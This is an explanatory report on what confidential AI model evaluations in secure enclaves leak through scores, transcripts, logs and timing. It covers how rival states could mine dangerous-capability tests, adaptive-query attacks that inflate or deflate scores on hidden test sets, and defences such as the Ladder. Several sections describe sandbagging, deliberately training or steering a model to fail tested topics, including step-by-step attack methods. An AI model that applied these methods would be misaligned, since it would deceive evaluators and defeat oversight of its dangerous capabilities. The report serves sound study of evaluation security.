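# Information leakage through the outputs of confidential AI model evaluations

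## What a confidential evaluation keeps secret and what it releases

In a confidential evaluation of an AI model, one party runs secret questions on another party's secret model inside sealed hardware, so that neither sees the other's material. The model owner is the company or state that holds the model. Its secret is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model; anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner. The evaluator supplies the test items, which are single questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Evaluators keep their items secret mainly because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

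An ordinary evaluation can expose one side's secrets to the other. The model owner can read any questions the evaluator sends to its online interface, and if the owner hands over the weights instead, the evaluator can keep a copy. Contracts and promises not to log the questions help, but they depend on trust, and a question can still end up in later training data by accident.

An enclave lets a model's owner and an evaluator run a test without giving each other the weights or the questions. It is a hardware-protected computing space that even the machine's operator cannot read, because the processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the fingerprints with a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (2025) calls this procedure by its standard name, remote attestation. Each party sends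 in its weights or questions only after checking that the signed fingerprints match those of the software it agreed to, and the computation starts once both have approved the code.

Even if all of this works perfectly, the test must release some result to be useful, and that result depends on both secret inputs.

### What a result implies about its inputs

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth, and he solved the problem with cryptography. An enclave can also solve it by running a program that both millionaires have checked. The program takes in the two bank balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down.

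Yao's privacy condition allows Alice to learn which fortunes Bob could have, given the answer and her own fortune, but nothing else. Suppose both fortunes are whole numbers of millions from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the program outputs only whether Alice has less than Bob. If Alice has 5 million and the answer is yes, Bob has between 6 and 10 million. If she has 9 million and gets the same answer, Bob must have 10 million. Alice then knows Bob's exact fortune, even though the protocol worked correctly and released only a yes or no.

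Yao also observed that no protocol can stop a participant from acting as if her fortune were a different number. For example, Alice can enter 5 when she has 9. If Bob agrees to repeat the comparison, she can determine any fortune of his from 1 to 10 with four well-chosen entries. The parties to an evaluation have the same freedom, since the evaluator picks the questions and the model owner picks the model.

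*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that nobody sees the weights or the questions during the computation, and enclaves are one way to provide it. Output privacy means that nobody can infer the weights or the questions from the results. An enclave alone does not provide output privacy, because it releases whatever the approved program outputs.

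### Counting what a score can carry

This kind of leakage is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities, three can distinguish eight, and in general a message with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits.

A test score is a message of this kind. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a system for testing models on private question sets, give the standard definition: each item gets a 1 if the model's answer matches the expected one and a 0 if it does not, and the accuracy is the mean of these marks. On *n* items the number of correct answers can be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n*, which makes *n* + 1 possible scores. Hence

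information in one score ≤ log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

The total score on a test of 200 items, each marked right or wrong, can reveal at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. Publishing the 200 separate marks would raise that limit to 200 bits. A score often reveals less than the limit because people already have some idea of what it will be. A model owner who knows that the score will fall between 150 and 170, with each value equally likely, learns about 4.4 bits from the exact figure.

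The one-bit limit applies to the average over the possible results, so an unlucky case can exceed it. When Alice has 9 million, the answer "less than Bob" has one chance in ten and carries 3.3 bits, while the opposite answer carries about 0.15. The average is just under half a bit, which is below the limit, but if Bob has 10 million, the answer reveals his exact wealth. The number of bits also does not measure how much the information matters. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a single bit, and it may be the one that the model owner most wants to hide.

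### The outputs and who sees them

The parties agree on a result format, the form in which results leave the enclave. It can range from a yes/no verdict, through per-topic scores, to full transcripts of the prompts and the model's answers. For the models it tests with its AILuminate safety benchmark, MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, publishes an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, when the parties submit their code, they decide whether one or both of them will receive the result.

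A run also has outputs that the agreement doesn't cover, including its logs, any error messages, and the time it takes. The table gives rough upper limits for a test of 200 right-or-wrong items.

| Output | Most it can carry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict (pass or fail) | 1 bit | The evaluator, the model owner or both, as agreed |
| Overall score | 7.7 bits | The same, and the public if either party publishes it |
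| Scores on ten topics of 20 items each | About 44 bits | The same as for the overall score |
| Transcripts, with answers of 500 tokens | About 1.7 million bits for the answers alone | Normally the evaluator, since the prompts are its secret |
| Logs | Depends on what the software records | Whoever has permission to read them, often both parties |
| Error messages | Depends on their wording | Whoever has to repair the run, which may be either party |
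| Running time | Depends on how finely an observer can measure it | Both parties and the machine's operator, whatever the agreement provides |

The figure for transcripts assumes that each token, a word or piece of a word, is equally likely to be any of the 100,000 in the model's vocabulary. Real text is much more predictable, so a transcript contains much less information than the figure suggests, though still thousands of times as much as a score can contain.

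Error messages can leak information to both the evaluator and the model owner, a risk that usually gets too little attention. If a long test item makes the model fail, the evaluator learns something about the longest input the model accepts. If the error message quotes the text that caused the failure, any of the model owner's engineers who read it will see a test question.

### Side channels and covert channels

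Concern about permitted outputs dates back half a century, to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer wants the program's answer but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

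One of Lampson's examples is the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to receive. A dishonest program can choose an amount that encodes some of the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a strict billing format could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. A score on 200 items can leak about as much. In another example, the program leaks data without sending anything, by varying how heavily it loads the machine. A second program on the same machine observes the changes in speed. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable encoding makes it reliable as long as the load has any effect on the machine.

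A side channel is an unintended signal of a computation, such as its duration or the size of its messages. A covert channel is any output or signal that one party deliberately uses to carry hidden information. It may be a permitted output, such as the bill, or a side effect that nobody agreed to release, such as the load on the machine. Lampson used "covert" more narrowly, for routes that nobody had meant for communication, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. For evaluations, it is more useful to ask whether anyone is deliberately sending information. Running time is a side channel when a run takes long because the model is large, but it is a covert channel if the model owner's code pauses for a second whenever a question mentions a particular pathogen.

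Only some of Lampson's remedies apply to confidential evaluations. He required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, and shutting down the enclave after each evaluation achieves that. His main rule, masking, was that the customer must determine everything the program puts into its outside channels. For instance, a customer can compute the correct bill in advance from a published price list. Masking could work for the running time of an evaluation, which the parties can fix beforehand, but it cannot work for the score, because the evaluator runs the test to learn the score. That leaves the less demanding alternative Lampson mentioned at the end of his note, accepting some leakage and limiting how much the channel can carry. He also dealt only with protecting the customer's secrets, noting that the program might need protection from the customer too but setting the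 matter aside. A confidential evaluation has to confine the model owner's code and the evaluator's code at once.

Some of these routes take far more skill to exploit than others. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations on a five-step scale of attacker capacity. They put systematic querying of an evaluation interface on the lowest step, within reach of hobby hackers, and attacks that measure timing or power consumption on the highest, which they reserve for well-resourced state campaigns. The rankings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a model owner should worry about the answers it has agreed to release before it worries about timing or power consumption.

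### What two pilots released

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a test of whether two organisations could jointly approve such a computation. The test used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the assets into the enclave, running the computation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

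Those results went only to the researcher who had initiated the run. The account does not specify which organisation the researcher belonged to, or whether the results were the model's answers, a score or both. Stakeholders at both organisations had access to a log of all actions recorded in the project, and they reviewed all of the code before signing it. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture (the arrangement of its layers). That did no harm with GPT-2, but it would with a proprietary model. The team listed this as a problem to solve, along with timing leaks between the processors of larger clusters.

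*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the second pilot, which used real secrets, for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, using prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

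The technical report on this pilot gives two conflicting descriptions of what left the enclave. According to the caption to its diagram, the enclave runs the benchmark and sends "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, which would mean one score or a few. According to the section on the experiment, however, AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the outputs, and AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs. Most likely, the diagram shows the general design and the experiment section describes this run. If so, AVERI received the model's answers in readable form, and the release was the size of a transcript.

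It is less clear what was released to Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, while Isaac and colleagues mention only the prompts. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. None of the three accounts says whether Google received a score. For the Singapore run, the technical report does not say who judged the answers or in what form they left the enclave. It also omits the scores and the number of prompts for both runs, so an outsider cannot calculate how many bits came out.

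### Two directions of leakage

Information can leak from the test to the model owner or from the model to the evaluator, and the two secrets differ greatly in size. A test of 200 questions, each 600 characters long, takes up less than a million bits as plain text and far fewer after compression. It is also easy to spoil, because a model owner who learns even a few questions can train on them. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. That is about a million times the upper limit for the transcripts in the table, so no evaluator will copy a model of that size bit by bit through its answers.

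The evaluator may not need the weights to copy a model's abilities, though. It could use distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs, and this requires only a good supply of answers. The two parties' interests therefore conflict over who should do the grading. Reading the answers itself let AVERI keep its prompts and grading hidden from Google, but Google had to release the answers to AVERI.

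## What a dangerous-capability test tells the state being tested

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause grave harm, such as through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If one state runs such a test on another state's model, the model's owner has reason to want the questions, both to prepare the model for them and to study what they disclose about the evaluator. The people who write such questions often know a great deal about weapons and weak points. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the roughly 100 staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from British intelligence agencies.

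### What a rival could read from the items

Test designers usually start from a threat model, a description of who might do harm, by what means and with what help from an AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends that tasks match the individual steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can use the whole set to estimate whether a model could complete the pathway. This is good design, but anyone who sees every task can reconstruct the pathway the designers had in mind. If 40 questions concern one family of viruses and two concern another, a rival can also guess which family worries the testing state more.

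The scoring rules contain the right answers, so they reveal what the testing state's experts know. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes a test that would contain especially sensitive knowledge. Leading biologists would train "spotter" models, each to recognise one threat known only to the biologists, and run them over transcripts in a secure setting. A rival that obtained a spotter's training data would learn the threat. The equivalent in a cyber test would be a task built on a software flaw that the testing state has found but not disclosed.

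Some test items could point to weak defences. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that estimating the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A public Chinese report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), illustrates the point. Two of its cyber tasks ask a model to get past a web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests to a website. One firewall has a common configuration mistake, and the other runs a well-known rule set that the testers chose to represent a properly hardened target. A reader learns which defence the testers rate highly and which mistake they think worth testing. This does no harm when the firewalls are generic, but it would if a state modelled the task on its own ministries' systems.

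The alarm threshold is the score at which the evaluator starts to worry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example in which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, and anything higher would call for more testing. A model owner that knows the threshold knows how capable its model can become before the evaluator looks more closely. Under a treaty, however, the threshold might not be secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules of the form "the model scores below Y on this test", and both states would presumably have to agree on Y.

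It is harder for the state being tested to infer what the evaluator cannot measure. The general weaknesses of evaluations are public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluators may miss whole categories of risk or fail to draw out a model's best performance. A leaked test would show which specific abilities it leaves out, but not why. The testers may have no way to measure a missing ability, consider it harmless, or think it too secret to put in any test.

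The test software can be sensitive as well. Bucknall and colleagues single out elicitation techniques, methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once such a technique, and it improved results on many tasks. A rival could use a new one to improve its own model directly. Enclaves make this problem worse in one respect, because both parties read the code before they approve it. An evaluator with a valuable technique has to include it in the secret input, or the model owner will see it before the test begins.

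### Three uses, and how much each one needs

A model owner could use leaked test content to train its model to get a particular score. The owner will usually want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and the model can hide the ability without losing it, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can already train models to underperform on chosen tests, sometimes only when the prompt lacks a password, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls making evaluations robust to such training "a very difficult open problem".

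A list of topics is probably enough for sandbagging. An owner that knows the test covers laboratory work with viruses can train the model to fail all such questions, whatever their wording. An owner that wants a high score, for instance on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, can use the list to write practice questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that scores can overstate a model's ability when test items merely resemble its training data.

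Such a list is also small. Suppose that a public catalogue contains 1,000 possible topics and the test covers ten of them. The number of possible selections is about 2.6 × 10²³, so identifying the right one takes

log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits.

Ten overall scores on a 200-item test could carry at most about 77 bits of information. A single 600-character item takes up 4,800 bits as plain text, or perhaps 1,000 after good compression.

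The owner could instead remove the dangerous ability only where the test looks for it. It might filter the listed pathogens out of the training data but leave closely related ones in. An investigator would then find no hidden skill in the tested area. The owner need not intend to deceive anyone, since engineers tend to fix whatever a test measures. The biosecurity review similarly notes that a lower score on WMDP, a public benchmark researchers use to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model, does not prove that the hazardous ability is gone. The owner again needs only a topic list, but knowing the threshold saves effort because the owner can stop as soon as the model scores below it. The threshold adds no more bits than one overall score.

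Anyone who wants to use the technical content itself needs much more information, including at least one full item and normally its answer. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) warned that publishing a bioterrorism test with its answers would amount to publishing an "FAQ" on the subject. He proposed publishing the questions in readable form but replacing each answer with its hash, a string that anyone can compute from the answer but nobody can feasibly reverse. A developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash. The method fails for answers that are easy to guess, since an attacker can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Bricman therefore recommended obscure answers and a hash slow enough to limit an ordinary processor core to about one guess a minute. Even then, the questions remain readable, so a model owner can still train its model to fail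 them.

A single leaked item would be more useful in some fields than in others. An attacker could exploit an undisclosed software flaw as soon as it understood the item, while one answer about a laboratory technique is a small part of a weapons programme. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a state that wanted to build a dangerous model could also use a complete test, with its scoring rules, to measure its progress. This would work even if every fact in the test were already public.

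### What testers have held back

The clearest documented case concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that after a year of tests, the agency had a list of indicators that could help distinguish dangerous conversations from legitimate ones. Anthropic used this work to build a classifier that flags harmful conversations.

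The NNSA still had to keep some of its information classified, so the two sides tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial cases that Anthropic generated from the agency's example prompts. The classifier reached 96% accuracy. In this case, a reduced form of the agency's knowledge was enough to build a working classifier, though example prompts and indicators do disclose something about what the agency looks for.

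The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a different reason for secrecy. It said that it kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation", and it restricted publication of results that touched on national security. But it openly named its main subjects, including chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. If a topic list is enough for sandbagging, this policy protects the individual questions better than it protects the test as a whole.

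Makers of biological tests have developed more detailed rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, set out three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers can publish the scientific domain, the general method and an example question that has hazardous details blacked out, such as the name of the virus. They should share full threat models only within trusted networks, and private datasets only with developers, evaluators and security officials who need them for a decision. McCaslin and colleagues also accept redacted examples, and they let a developer withhold sensitive details from the public if an independent body receives those details and vouches for them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly divides its biological and chemical tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use knowledge and private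 tests of high-risk knowledge.

The documented cases involve agencies and companies from the same country or friendly ones, or they concern what the public may see. None was a test between rivals. The argument that a rival state would mine a test for intelligence is based on what such tests contain, and Bucknall and colleagues present it as a risk to consider, without an example of it happening. The closest documented cross-border case is in the Chinese report with the firewall tasks, whose researchers lacked access to hazardous private datasets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, but that doesn't establish that anyone refused them access because they were Chinese.

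Arms control offers some indirect support. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Those secrets were commercial, but the episode shows that a state may forgo verification to protect its secrets. Violations can then go undetected. The convention had no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

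### The case for sharing tests

Much of what a rival might infer is already public, because AI companies announce which of their danger thresholds a model has reached. *BioTIER* (2026) collects several such announcements, including Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.8 falls short of its threshold for helping experts to develop novel biological weapons. On the Chinese side, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts published "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, covering dangers including cyberattacks and biological threats. It also cites a United Nations scientific panel that called for shared, standardised thresholds. A threshold is more useful for warnings between two states when both know it.

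These published thresholds are mostly descriptions, though, and often omit the exact trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 10% for defining its thresholds in numbers, because its framework named the benchmarks it would use but not the scores that would trigger action. A leaked test could still reveal those scores.

Tests also become outdated quickly. The UK institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The UK government later reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By spring 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. Once every new model passes a test, keeping it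 secret does little for measurement, but its technical content can stay dangerous for much longer. A method for making a pathogen more harmful still works after models learn to describe it, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value once people patch it.

Sharing could also build trust. Scher and Thiergart argue that evaluating another country's models could slow a race by showing each side that the other is keeping to an agreement. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) predicts that the United States and China would have to start with less sensitive subjects, which could help them reach later agreements. Nuclear rivals have cooperated in harder cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors work physically close to sensitive missile and warhead designs, under many precautions. In the early 1960s the United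 States also shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

These precedents make a stronger case for sharing methods than for sharing questions. Anthropic likewise planned to share its approach to nuclear safeguards as a blueprint for other developers, which is possible without revealing the NNSA's classified knowledge.

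Whether a leak would matter depends mainly on what the rival already knows. A state with an advanced weapons programme would learn little from a question based on published virology, although the choice of question might still interest its intelligence services. A question based on an undisclosed software flaw would be valuable to almost anyone. It also matters whether the evaluator can replace questions. New questions on the same topics prevent a model from scoring well by memorising the old answers, but they don't help if its owner has trained it to fail at the whole subject. A high score on new questions is therefore good evidence of ability even when the owner knew the topics, but a low score is weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator can rule out this kind of deliberate failure, known as sandbagging.

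An evaluator could avoid much of the danger by leaving out every item whose answer is secret. Bucknall and colleagues go further and suggest cooperating on subjects such as false or biased content, where tests need not reveal sensitive knowledge. But rival states would most want to test each other's models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and those tests are the hardest to share.

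## How repeated scores reveal a hidden test set

A model owner that never sees a test can still learn about it from its models' scores. If the evaluator reuses the same items for each new version of a model, the owner can use earlier scores to guide later versions. Submissions chosen this way are called adaptive queries. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), a chapter that also covers how to run fair contests, describes repeated scoring on a fixed test set as a slow information leak.

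### One score and many scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items and the score is the share of right answers. One score carries at most 10 bits of information about all 1,000 answers. Someone who submits random guesses and scores 51% learns that each guess has a 51% chance of being right, which is almost no help with any particular item.

Even many scores do little harm if the owner fixes all its models before it sees any of them. Each score estimates a model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an endless supply of similar items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that any of *k* scores on *n* items misses the true accuracy by more than ε:

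probability of a miss ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

When one model is tested on 1,000 items, its score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true value with at least 95% probability. For 400 models fixed in advance, all 400 scores are within 7.0 points of their true values with the same probability. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

This reasoning fails once the owner uses earlier scores to design a model, because the model then depends on the test items. It can score far higher on those items than on new ones, a problem called overfitting. This can happen even if only the last model in a long series of submissions is designed using earlier scores.

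### The voting attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On the 1,000-item test, a slightly improved version works like this:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit them all.
2. Invert each sheet that scores below half, changing every yes to no and every no to yes.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 400 sheets.
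4. Submit the resulting sheet.

Blum and Hardt discarded the low-scoring answer sheets. The code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) inverts them instead, so it uses every sheet.

A random sheet has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8. Its average distance from 500, in either direction, is 15.8 × √(2/π) ≈ 12.6. After the inversions, no sheet has fewer than 500 right answers, so the average sheet has 512.6 and each of its votes is right with probability 0.5126.

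On any one item, an average of about 205 of the 400 sheets are therefore right, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 200 sheets are right, which is about half a standard deviation below the average. Under a normal approximation, the majority has a 69% chance of being right, so the final sheet gets about 690 of the 1,000 items right.

The same method gets 50% on fresh items, because the sheets were coin tosses and the fresh items did not affect which sheets the attacker inverted. The final score is therefore 19 points too high, although the 400 earlier scores were probably all within 7 points of the truth.

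The attack works because the tiny advantages of the sheets add up faster than their random errors do. With *k* sheets the surplus of right votes grows in proportion to *k*, while the random variation grows only with √*k*. The expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of submissions to items matters, so small tests are much easier to attack. On a test of 200 items, 400 random sheets would give a final score of about 87%, and even ten would give 57%. Discarding the low sheets on the 1,000-item test, as Blum and Hardt did, gives 64%.

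If the evaluator reports exact scores, an attacker can also change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. Revealing 400 answers this way takes 401 submissions, and guessing the other 600 brings the total score to about 70%. But rounding scores to the nearest per cent hides most single changes. The voting attack uses only whether each score is above or below half, and Blum and Hardt state that it still works when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 3 points on this test.

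They simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards a public ranking. They reported scores to five decimal places, as did Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests. The attack strongly inflated the public score, but the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which labels counted.

### When the questions are hidden too

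In a typical contest of this kind, entrants can see the questions but not the labels (the right answers), so they can submit a list of answers without saying how they produced them. In an enclave, the questions are secret too, so the model owner has to submit a model that will answer whatever the evaluator asks.

The voting attack still works after this change. Hardt replaced the random answer sheets with random functions, which answer yes or no to any input. A model owner could build such a function by combining the text of a question with a secret number, hashing the two together, and answering yes if the hash is even. Using 400 secret numbers gives 400 models. The final model contains all 400 numbers and a list of those whose models scored below half. For each question, it computes the 400 answers, inverts those from the listed numbers, and takes a majority vote. It would score about 69%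 on the hidden test without its owner having read any of the questions.

However, the owner gains less than a contest entrant would. An entrant who has inferred some labels can match them to the questions, train on them or pass them on. The owner in an enclave has only 400 facts about which secret numbers led to good scores, and these are useless without the questions. The attack inflates a score, but extracting the questions requires models built for that purpose.

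An inflated score can still mislead the evaluator, especially if the attacker starts with a good model. Suppose the model answers 600 items correctly and can only guess at the other 400, and the attacker can tell which ones those are. An honest version would score about 80%. If the attacker submits 400 versions that guess differently, then combines their guesses in a vote based on how each version's score compares with the average, the vote gets about 79% of the uncertain items right and raises the total score to about 91%.

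Random guessing doesn't work for open-ended tasks, where a random answer is almost never right. The owner can instead choose at random between two competent models for each question. The same method can lower a score. On a dangerous-capability test, the final model could answer each question with whichever of the two models is more likely to fail, according to the votes, and keep its ordinary ability outside the test.

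The attack is easy to notice, because few developers have an honest reason to submit 400 versions of a model to one test. Comparing the model's score with its score on new questions would also expose the attack, unless the evaluator has already used all its questions.

### Reading many labels from one score

Some scores reveal far more than the share of right answers. One is log-loss, a common measure for models that state a probability instead of a yes or no. If the model gives probability *x* to yes, its loss on that item is −ln *x* when the answer is yes and −ln(1 − *x*) when it is no. The score is the average loss over all items.

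Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, proved that a single log-loss score can reveal every label if the evaluator reports it with unlimited precision. One of their methods treats the labels as the digits of a binary number. For four yes-or-no items, the attacker predicts yes with probabilities of 2/3, 4/5, 16/17 and 256/257. The total loss is then exactly ln 2 lower if the first label is yes rather than no, and yes labels on the next three items lower it by 2, 4 and 8 times ln 2, respectively.

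If all four answers were no, the total loss would be ln(3 × 5 × 17 × 257) ≈ 11.09. Suppose the evaluator reports an average loss of 0.520, for a total of 2.08. The difference is 9.01, or 13 times ln 2. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, the answers are yes, no, yes, yes.

Limited precision weakens the attack considerably. By the seventh item, the required probability is so close to 1 that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The number of printed digits also limits the attack. A score printed with 15 digits has 10¹⁵ possible values, so it can distinguish the labels of at most 49 items. A log-loss printed with three digits can reveal at most about ten labels. Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that a submission could reveal about 90 labels with 15 digits if the evaluator also reports the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks the yes items above the no items. At that rate, 12 submissions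 would cover a test of 1,000 items. However, the estimate is a rough count of possible values and doesn't come with a set of predictions that achieves it.

In an enclave, the model would also have to tell the items apart, for instance by counting them if they always arrive in the same order. Its owner would then know that the answer to item 17 is yes without knowing the question, and the next version could answer it correctly.

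### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a model clearly beats the best one so far. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 5 percentage points, and set the best error so far to infinity.
2. Run each new model on the hidden items and compute its error rate.
3. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and record it as the new best.
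4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

For example, if the best error so far is 30%, a model with an error of 26% gets the answer "30%", and a model with an error of 23% gets "25%". The first model's owner can't tell whether the model was slightly better than the previous best or much worse.

The Ladder promises less than an accurate score for every model. It promises only that the published best is always close to the true error of the best model submitted so far. With a suitable step, the largest gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of

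(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

for *k* submissions and *n* items. If the evaluator publishes every score, the voting attack produces a gap of the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions.

The proof counts how many different exchanges are possible. With a step of 5 points, the published error can improve only about 20 times, however many models the owner submits. Anyone who knows which submissions set a new record, and what the new values were, can reconstruct everything the owner was told. That takes at most

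(1/η + 2) · log₂(4*k*/η) bits,

or about 330 bits for 400 submissions. By comparison, 400 exact scores on 1,000 items could carry almost 4,000 bits. An owner that follows a fixed strategy can only ever submit models from the set that these 2³³⁰ possible exchanges lead to. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the whole set as though the owner had fixed it in advance. The set is enormous, but only its logarithm affects the margin.

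The resulting guarantee is very weak for small tests. With 400 submissions, 1,000 items and the most favourable step size, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that the best published score is within about 34 points of its true value. With 100,000 items, the margin is about 7 points. The dangerous-capability tests described so far have hundreds of items at most, so the guarantee offers them no real protection.

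In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by checking whether each improvement is statistically significant. Under the voting attack with 4,000 labels, its error was no larger than expected from picking the best of many random sheets. Among 400 random sheets, only six or seven on average beat all those before them, so the attacker gets six or seven useful replies instead of 400.

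The Ladder also did little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality. Among the top ten, it swapped sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and reordered places five to seven in the public one. The differences were not statistically significant.

Hardt later found a way around the original algorithm. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can get them wrong on purpose at first and correct a few with each submission. Each new model then beats the record and gets a reply, which also reveals information about the items the attacker doesn't know. A model owner would usually know enough answers to do this, because a capable model can answer many questions with near certainty. Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparisons and the published scores, and its error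 shrinks faster than the original's as tests get larger.

For a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator could reverse the Ladder and tell the owner only when a model is clearly more capable than all earlier ones. An owner trying to lower its score would then get no feedback on its progress. The evaluator could still see every score, since only the replies to the owner need to be limited.

### Several criteria, several winners

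The Ladder assumes a single ranking, but evaluations often report several scores. MLCommons, for example, grades each type of hazard. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several scores can undo much of the Ladder's protection.

For example, three models might be tested on two tasks. Their error rates are 10% and 90% for the first model, 40% and 40% for the second, and 90% and 10% for the third. The second model is best if both tasks count equally, but the third is best if only the second task counts. A Ladder for the equally weighted average would give no new information about the third model, but an evaluator that supports both rankings has to report the third model's improvement on the second task.

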